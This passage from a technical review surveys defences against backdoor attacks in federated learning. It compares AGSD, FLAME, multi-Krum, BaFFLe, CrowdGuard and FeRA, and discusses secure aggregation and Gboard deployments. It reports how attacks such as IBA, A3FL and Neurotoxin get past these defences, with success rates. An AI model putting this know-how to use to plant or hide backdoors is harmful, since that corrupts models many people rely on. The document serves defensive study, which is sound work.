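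Not every backdoor produces low variance. The Anticipate attack deliberately adds variance, and it succeeded 95.5% of the time against the uniformity test alone. Adding a second test, for unusually high variance, reduced this to 1.8%. Obioma and colleagues thus report the kind of ablation that is missing for AGSD. When they used CIFAR-100 images to protect a CIFAR-10 model, Neurotoxin's success rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.6%. With very strong skew, the average success rate of eight attacks was 7.6%, and the worst was 18.7%.

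### Clients as judges

Clients have data that the server lacks, so the server can ask them to help detect backdoors. In BaFFLe, selected clients test the new global model on their own data and compare its errors in each class with those of earlier accepted models. If enough of them vote against the new model, the server returns to the last accepted one.

BaFFLe can miss a good backdoor because such a backdoor hardly changes the model's errors on clean data. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks against BaFFLe still succeeded more than 45% of the time on average. It detected attacks on text classifiers better than attacks on image classifiers, because the text backdoor they used disturbed ordinary predictions more. When BaFFLe rejects a global model, it also discards the honest clients' updates from that round, and it does not identify the attacker.

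CrowdGuard addresses both problems. Clients examine each other's individual models and compare hidden-layer activations instead of counting errors. This would normally expose each client's model to its peers, so the examination runs inside trusted hardware that keeps the models secret. Malicious clients can still submit false verdicts, and the server has to filter these out, which again requires an honest majority.

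### Planted markers and synthetic images

A server can also change the model before sending it out and observe how local training affects the change. BackdoorIndicator, from 2024, trains the global model to assign chosen labels to images from outside the task. Honest training should gradually erase this behaviour, whereas training a backdoor tends to preserve it. The server flags clients whose models still give those labels.

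Coward (2025) uses the opposite signal. It plants a marker designed to collide with a later backdoor, and flags clients as suspicious if their training erases the marker. Either effect can occur, depending on how the marker relates to the attacker's backdoor. The server does not know that backdoor, so it cannot be sure in advance which effect will dominate.

SafeFL (2025) and SD-CSFL (2026) leave the model alone and test it on synthetic images. SafeFL generates these from a sequence of past global models, which spares the server from collecting real data. SD-CSFL includes a score based on entropy, which is the closest relative of AGSD's confidence measure. If a model gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$, the entropy of its answer is

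$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

A certain answer has an entropy of zero, and an even spread over ten classes has an entropy of 2.30. Here, too, it matters whether we average the answers before computing the entropy or average the entropies afterwards. Suppose one model is certain that the first of two images shows a cat and the second shows a truck, while another model is certain that both show a cat. Each individual answer has zero entropy, so averaging the entropies cannot separate the models. The entropy of the average answer can, because it is 0.69 for the first model and 0 for the second. AGSD's $\eta$, the largest entry of the average answer, also separates them, since it is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second.

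Perturbing an image pushes a model towards a wrong class. Without that pressure, a backdoored model may well classify a realistic synthetic image normally, because the attacker trains it to behave normally on ordinary images. In experiments by Mu and colleagues, backdoored models assigned perturbed images to the target class far more often than clean models did. Both kinds of model should assign unperturbed images from ten equally common classes to the target class about 10% of the time. However, client models also differ in how easily a perturbation fools them, for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. A test on plain synthetic images avoids that source of error. Nobody seems to have compared AGSD with SD-CSFL on the same client models, so it is unclear whether the benefit of perturbation outweighs the error it introduces.

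### Hardening the model instead of rejecting clients

In FLIP, first released in 2022, honest clients defend the model while they train it. Each client reconstructs patterns that could serve as triggers, adds them to its own images, and trains on these images with the correct labels. This trains the model to ignore such patterns. The server doesn't have to decide who is malicious, so a client with rare data can keep contributing. However, clients have to repeat a slow search for triggers on phones or hospital computers.

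FedBAP also uses adversarial perturbations to defend against backdoors. It builds perturbations that imitate a trigger and trains the model to classify the altered images correctly, so that it relies less on the real trigger. AGSD uses perturbations only for measurement, and the server discards the perturbed images afterwards. In experiments by Mu and colleagues, training backdoored models on perturbed images weakened the backdoors, which supports FedBAP's approach quite directly. If honest clients trained their models this way and malicious ones did not, AGSD's perturbations might separate the two groups better, though this is a guess.

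Clipping and noise protect more generally. Clipping limits how far a few clients can move the model in one round, and noise masks the small changes that remain. CRFL applies both to the global model's parameters and can then certify some predictions, proving that a sufficiently small attack could not have changed them. The guarantee does not cover larger attacks, and Fang and Chen found that the noise needed for a useful guarantee can ruin the model. Clipping alone also does little against optimised triggers. In tests by Dao and colleagues, it reduced A3FL's success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 96.9% to 90.0%, and IBA still succeeded every time.

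### Assumptions and costs

The table compares defences meant to identify malicious clients or reject a poisoned model. For methods that run models on the server's images, the figures in the last column are for ten clients and count a gradient as three classifications.

| Defence | Data the server needs | Honest majority | Persistent identities | Behaviour on skewed data | Extra computation per round |
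|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGSD | About 50 images, possibly from another task | No | Yes | Often fails to train under strong skew | About 650 image classifications |
| Multi-Krum | None | Yes | No | Caught 83% of fixed-pattern updates on CIFAR-10, 26% on FEMNIST | Distances between updates |
| FLAME | None | Yes | No | Caught 12% on CIFAR-10, 69% on FEMNIST | Similarities and clustering |
| MESAS | None | Yes | No | Already lost accuracy on even data when attackers often had a majority | Several statistics per update |
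| FedMAST | None, but a clean history helps | Tested up to half malicious | Yes | Rejected 24–29% of honest updates under LGA | 9.1% more running time |
| Representational dissimilarity | 100 clean images per class | Yes | No | F1 score of 0.97 under mild skew | 10,000 image classifications on CIFAR-10 |
| FeRA | 64 images, possibly from another task | Yes | No | Average attack success of 7.6% under very strong skew | About 700 image classifications |
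| BaFFLe | None | Yes | No | F1 score about 20 points below representational dissimilarity | Testing by clients, and repeated rounds after a rejection |
| CrowdGuard | None | Yes | No | Judges have skewed data themselves | Testing by clients in trusted hardware |
| BackdoorIndicator | Images from outside the task | No | No | Rejected nearly all clients in one benchmark | Planting and testing a marker |

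Unlike most defences, AGSD does not need an honest majority of clients. This is valuable if attackers control 45% of clients but matters little if they control only 10%. In the latter case, a server could choose a method that needs a majority and avoid AGSD's poor performance on skewed data. FeRA would be an obvious candidate, since it needs about as many images and as much computation as AGSD but no client histories. However, only its developers have reported its low attack success rates.

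### Results under common settings

The *BackFed* benchmark provides the best independent evidence on several of these methods, although it doesn't include AGSD. Dao and colleagues built it because earlier papers had tested attacks and defences under very different conditions. The papers differed in whether attackers submitted a single update or sent updates continuously, whether malicious clients shared one dataset or had their own, and what Dirichlet parameter they used, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

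The choice of which attackers take part in each round can decide the result of a comparison. The attack that divides a trigger among clients originally assumed that all the attackers take part in the same rounds. When Dao and colleagues sampled the attackers at random, the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 without a defence, compared with 58.2% for an undivided trigger. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer, the success rates were 0.2% for the divided trigger and 65.2% for the undivided one.

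The researchers also found errors in published attack code. The code for the A3FL attack allowed impossible pixel values, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. The code for the 3DFed attack contained a mistake that impaired DeepSight, the defence the attack was meant to beat.

Under common settings, the ranking of detectors changed with the dataset. Against a fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, multi-Krum caught 83% of malicious updates and DeepSight caught 10%. On FEMNIST, DeepSight caught 94% and multi-Krum 26%. The benchmark also gave multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have. Multi-Krum therefore rejected no updates in rounds without an attack.

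Some of the detectors did worse than guessing. When 10% of clients are malicious and the server samples ten out of 100, malicious updates make up about 15% of all updates in rounds that contain at least one. A server that rejected every update in these rounds would have a precision of 15% and a recall of 100%. BackdoorIndicator came close to this against IBA on CIFAR-10, with a precision of 13.5% and a recall of 99.3%. In rounds without attackers, it rejected 99.1% of honest updates.

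FLAME's precision against the fixed pattern was only 4.1%, so most of the clients it rejected were honest. Rejecting honest clients gives the remaining malicious updates more weight. The attack succeeded 84.2% of the time with FLAME and 58.2% with plain averaging.

Good detection did not guarantee protection either. In Dao and colleagues' table, multi-Krum scored above 80% on both precision and recall against IBA on CIFAR-10, yet the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Those scores conflict with their statement that precision and recall collapsed against optimised triggers. IBA's trigger already worked on many images before any poisoning, and rejecting clients cannot remove a weakness that the clean model has. AGSD reduced IBA's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 6–9%, but it was tested on a version of the attack that reached only 73% without a defence, so the result may not hold against the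 stronger version.

Some results were the same on both CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. IBA was the strongest of the five attacks, and the divided trigger was the weakest. Three groups also agree that robust learning rate, which reverses a parameter's change when too few clients agree on its direction, often suppresses backdoors but can badly damage the model. In training without an attack, Dao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-10. Obioma and colleagues measured a smaller drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack, of about nine points.

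Two of these groups ranked FLAME and multi-Krum in opposite order. With a fixed pattern on skewed CIFAR-10 data, Dao and colleagues measured attack success rates of 84% for FLAME and 12% for multi-Krum. With Neurotoxin at the same level of skew, Obioma and colleagues measured 12% for FLAME and 88% for multi-Krum. Both groups used ResNet-18, 100 clients with ten per round, 10% malicious clients and 2,000 rounds of training before the attack. The attacks differ, but Obioma and colleagues found nearly the same rates with a simple patch on evenly divided data. Other differences include the server's learning rate, the length of the attack and the information given to multi-Krum. It is not clear which of these reversed the order.

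Results from separate papers cannot be ranked against each other, even when the dataset and network have the same names. Dao and colleagues averaged attack success over the last 30 rounds of the attack, Subramanian and colleagues averaged it over the last 100 rounds of training, and Ali and colleagues could restore an earlier model before measuring it. Clean accuracy also varies between papers. In FedMAST's experiments, a network with 0.27 million parameters reached about 95% on CIFAR-10, while *BackFed*'s network, with about 40 times as many parameters, reached 74%. A 20-point difference in accuracy between two defences may therefore come from the models they started with.

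The review by Abad and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in research on backdoor defences generally. Most papers did not report running time or memory, and few tested attacks that leave the labels of poisoned images correct. However, about 80% provided source code, so others can repeat their experiments under common settings.

AGSD is not among the 183 papers either. The review took 181 of them from nine conferences, which do not include ACSAC, and added two older defences because many papers use them for comparison. A benchmark that included AGSD would first have to decide what data the server may hold. Abad and colleagues treat a clean held-out set as a standard assumption, but Dao and colleagues rule it out, so under their rules AGSD could run only with images from outside the training task.

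## What real deployments allow

AGSD's server has to run each client's model on the perturbed images, so it needs to see every model separately. Google has trained phone keyboard models under a protocol that prevents the server from seeing individual clients' models.

### How three clients add up their updates in secret

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose three clients have the one-number updates 4, 7 and −2. They calculate modulo 100, so only the last two digits count and −2 is the same as 98.

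1. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask that the server doesn't know. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 50, clients 1 and 3 on 20, and clients 2 and 3 on 31. The lower-numbered client of the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.
2. Each client adds a second, private mask: 15 for client 1, 60 for client 2 and 8 for client 3.
3. Client 1 uploads 4 + 50 + 20 + 15 = 89. Client 2 uploads 7 − 50 + 31 + 60 = 48. Client 3 uploads −2 − 20 − 31 + 8 = −45, which is 55.
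4. The server adds the uploads and gets 192, or 92. The pairwise masks have cancelled. The server then learns the private masks, subtracts their total of 83, and is left with 9, the sum of the three updates.

Phones often lose their connection halfway through a round, so each client splits the secrets used to generate its masks into shares and distributes them beforehand. In the three-user example in *LightSecAgg* (2021), a secret can be recovered from any two shares, but not from one. If client 3 disappears before uploading, the server adds the masked values from clients 1 and 2, 89 and 48, to get 137, which is 37 modulo 100. This sum still contains client 3's pairwise masks, so clients 1 and 2 supply the shares needed to recover them. Subtracting these masks (51) and the two private masks (75) leaves 11 modulo 100, the sum of the two clients' original values, 4 and 7.

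The private mask guards against a dishonest server. Without it, client 3 would upload 47. The server could pretend that client 3 had dropped out, collect client 3's pairwise masks, and add them to the late upload to get 98, which is −2. With the private mask, the server gets only 6, which reveals nothing. *FederBoost* (2020) explains that an honest client never hands over shares of both kinds of mask for the same client. It also uses a simpler protocol for large organisations, which it assumes don't drop out.

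A server that receives only the sum of the clients' updates can still compute a plain average and attack it with FGSM to produce AGSD's perturbed images. However, it can't rescale or cluster the individual updates, or run the clients' models. It could send the images to the clients and request their models' predictions, but a malicious client could reply with an honest model's predictions. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that the encryption also lets an attacker submit any parameters.

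### Testing models the server cannot see

A workaround is to run the protocol in small groups and test each group's average as if it came from a single client. This works badly when attackers are common. If 10% of clients are malicious, about 65% of groups of ten contain at least one attacker, and rejecting those groups would discard most of the honest clients. At AGSD's figure of 45% malicious clients, only 17% of groups of three would be free of attackers. When attackers are rare, most groups are clean, but averaging dilutes a single malicious update in a group of ten tenfold before the test.

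Small groups also weaken privacy, because a malicious service provider needs only nine fake clients to isolate someone in a group of ten. Daly, Eichner and colleagues warn in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) that such a provider could inject crafted messages into secure aggregation to extract information about one person, and they call scalable defences an open problem.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) names two general ways to compute any function on private client data. The first is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate jointly on data that none of them can read. For example, a client with the update 4 could send 61 to one server and 43 to another. Each number looks random, but they add up to 104, and keeping only the last two digits gives 4. *DP2Guard* (2025) uses two servers to filter updates jointly, assuming that the servers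 don't collude and that at most half the clients are malicious. AGSD would take much more work because it runs images through a neural network, which performs millions of multiplications per image. Adding split numbers is easy, but multiplying them usually requires the servers to exchange messages. With ten clients and 50 images, the servers would have to run such a network 500 times in every round.

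The second is trusted hardware, a processor that shields a program and its memory even from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. AGSD could run there almost unchanged. *Voltran* (2024) describes an earlier system, SEAR, that ran a different robust aggregation rule on Intel's SGX processors. The whole federation depended on a single server, and SEAR had to work around the limited protected memory. Ten copies of ResNet-18 take up about 440 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

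### Google's move to trusted hardware

The 2022 survey *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* judged the original secure aggregation protocol too inefficient for large federations. According to Daly and colleagues, a more efficient version can handle models with millions of parameters and thousands of clients per round, and Google used it for language models in its Gboard keyboard and for text selection on Android. They stress that coordination is difficult because phones have to wait for one another, and more of them drop out the longer they wait.

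Google has since changed the design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of model updates. Only trusted hardware can decrypt the data, and only to run programs that Google has published in advance. An English keyboard model took three weeks to train this way, compared with two months for its predecessor, and typing quality stayed about the same in a live test. So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters.

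Because the published program now computes the updates, a malicious phone can't enlarge its own update or hide a backdoor in parameters of its choice, but it can still upload poisoned examples. The program has access to each phone's data and could in principle compute a separate model for each phone, test it on perturbed images, and store trust histories in encrypted form.

Differential privacy is difficult to combine with AGSD. It guarantees that removing any one phone's data would barely change the probability of releasing a given model, which requires a cap on each phone's influence. In AGSD, a single phone can change which of two clusters is chosen, and therefore whether many other phones' updates count, so the usual privacy calculation would no longer hold.

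Differential privacy offers some protection because it clips each phone's contribution and adds noise. In the English model, the noise in any one direction had a standard deviation about five times the largest contribution a single phone could make in a round. This would mask one malicious phone, but not 650 phones pushing in the same direction. The noise also partly cancels over later rounds, so it protects less over a whole training run.

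The hardware isn't perfectly secure either. In their 2026 paper, Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted processors have known weaknesses.

### Phones and institutions

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of federation. A "cross-device" federation has thousands to billions of phones, and the server picks a small fraction of them in each round. A "cross-silo" federation has up to about 100 institutions, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. AGSD's main simulations match neither kind, because they have 100 clients but use only ten in each round.

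AGSD doesn't need an honest majority in each round, but this helps little in either kind of deployment as long as most clients overall are honest. If 45 of 100 institutions are malicious and all 100 take part in every round, the honest ones always outnumber them by 55 to 45. Google's keyboard training used 6,500 phones per round. Even if 45% of all phones were malicious, a random sample of that size would have less than a one in a trillion chance of containing a malicious majority. Malicious majorities arise mainly when each round uses a small random sample of clients.

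Trust histories depend even more on the type of federation. The table shows the total number of places in all rounds divided by the number of clients that contributed or, for the simulations, the number of clients in the federation. The second row is hypothetical.

| Federation | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | Average participations per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGSD's simulations on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB | 100 | 10 | 500 | 50 |
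| Institutions that always take part | 50 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Gboard, Japanese, old system | 8.5 million | 6,500 | 3,000 | 2.3 |
| Gboard, Japanese, new system | 17.8 million | 6,500 | 3,000 | 1.1 |
| Gboard, English, new system | 11.8 million | 6,500 | 5,000 | 2.8 |
| *BackFed*'s simulation of Reddit users, attack phase | 83,293 | 100 | 300 | 0.4 |

Of the 35.5 million phones that were available to the old Gboard system at some point, 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. In 5,000 rounds of English training, no phone could take part more than eight times under the old system or three times under the new one.

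A history of one to three entries is almost useless. If phones start with a score of zero, the server would reject each phone's first contribution, or about 91% of all contributions in the new Japanese training run. If they start with a positive score, the server would hardly ever exclude a phone because of its history, and an attacker with many phones could use each of them once.

The history works as intended for institutions, and contracts make it hard for them to return under a new name. But an institution could still build up trust before it attacks.

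Scale is another obstacle when the clients are phones. Storing 6,500 client models of 10 million parameters each would take 260 gigabytes, and clustering them would require about 21 million pairwise comparisons.

### How many clients an attacker controls

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker can realistically compromise at most about 0.1% of phones if it only poisons their data, and about 0.01% if it has to break into them and manipulate their updates. Gboard had roughly a billion installations, so compromising 45% would take 450 million phones, which would cost more than $11 billion at the group's assumed price of $25 each. Even 0.01% is 100,000 phones. An attacker could take over existing phones instead of buying them, but would then have to evade malware detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Someone able to do that could make money more directly,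 for example by stealing bank logins.

If 0.01% of phones are malicious, a round of 6,500 phones includes 0.65 malicious ones on average. At 0.1% the average is 6.5, and at 45% it is 2,925. A single malicious phone has a weight of 1/6,500 in the provisional aggregate, so perturbations computed on that aggregate would carry practically no trace of its backdoor.

The low estimates come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not from counting attackers. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they knew such systems well but also had a stake in them. The paper studies attacks that reduce overall accuracy, which may need more clients than a backdoor does. The slow backdoor attack in *Mingling with the Good* could succeed with 0.1% of clients.

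Without a defence, even a tiny share of malicious clients can do harm. When 0.01% of clients manipulated their updates, accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 73.4% under plain averaging. With simple defences such as a cap on the size of updates, even 1% of malicious clients usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely when the clients are institutions, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. In a small consortium, though, one compromised hospital out of five is already 20% of the clients.

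*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) objects that low estimates apply only to well-protected applications. Houmansadr also co-wrote the earlier paper, so the objection partly refines its position. Gboard and Siri have defences against fake clients, but an app built on third-party software may not, and one computer can imitate many phones with free emulators. The paper associates this kind of attack with shares above 10%. It also describes a hybrid attacker who compromises a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the images to make many fake clients more effective. Internet-connected cameras and routers are possible targets because attackers can rent hijacked ones.

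Recent experiments still assume a wide range of shares of malicious clients. Dao and colleagues assume 10%, *XFED* (2026) varies the share from 1% to 30%, and *FedLNS* (2026), a defence for language models, tests 0% to 40% of 200 clients. These are experimental settings, not newer estimates of the threat. A share of 45% seems plausible only for a very small consortium or an application that lets almost anyone create clients.

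### Finding test inputs

A server that trains an image classifier can usually find images. It can take them from a public dataset, although AGSD's results with unrelated images were much worse when client data was skewed. It can also generate them, as Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues (2026) do in *SD-CSFL*. Hospitals could each donate a few scans, but a malicious member would then know part of the test.

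Many federated models don't process images. FGSM can handle speech without much difficulty, since a recording is a list of numbers that it can shift slightly. Text is harder because a language model receives words or word fragments, called tokens, and a user can't type anything partway between "good" and "bad".

The model does convert each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the server can perturb that instead:

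$$e' = e + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_e J\right)$$

The embedding table is part of the model, so two independently trained models may represent the same word with unrelated numbers. Clients in one round all start from the same table, which should make transfer possible. The server could feed the same perturbed embeddings directly into every client's model.

Alternatively, the server could replace whole tokens. Swapping a token with embedding $e$ for one with embedding $v$ raises the loss by about $(v-e)\cdot\nabla_e J$, so the server can rank all possible replacements with a single gradient. But a swap is a large change, which makes the approximation less reliable, and it may change the meaning enough that the original label is no longer correct.

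AGSD's scores would also need to change. In sentiment analysis with two classes, a successful perturbation makes the model label positive texts negative and negative texts positive. If the test set is balanced, clean and backdoored models both predict an even split, and only the texts whose labels don't flip can distinguish them. Next-word prediction has too many classes. With 10,000 possible words and 50 test texts, the average standard deviation is at most 0.0007, so after the softmax, the client with the most varied predictions would score less than 0.1% higher than the one with the least varied.

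Ali and colleagues tested only image classifiers. *BackFed* includes sentiment analysis and next-word prediction, so it could be a starting point for testing a text version of their method.

### What operators have published

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in production, and Mozaffari and colleagues repeated this in 2024. Google's papers of 2024 and 2026 describe clipping and noise for privacy but no test for backdoored clients, and neither reports a backdoor in a deployed model. Ali and colleagues write that practitioners regard backdoors as one of the most worrying threats to federated learning, citing a 2020 paper on industry views, but this doesn't show that attacks have occurred.

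The lack of public reports is weak evidence that attacks don't happen. A company may keep its defences and incidents secret. A backdoored keyboard would behave normally until someone typed the trigger, and under secure aggregation the operator would have no individual updates to examine afterwards. The lack of reports fits equally well with the view that attacking a large federation isn't worth it.
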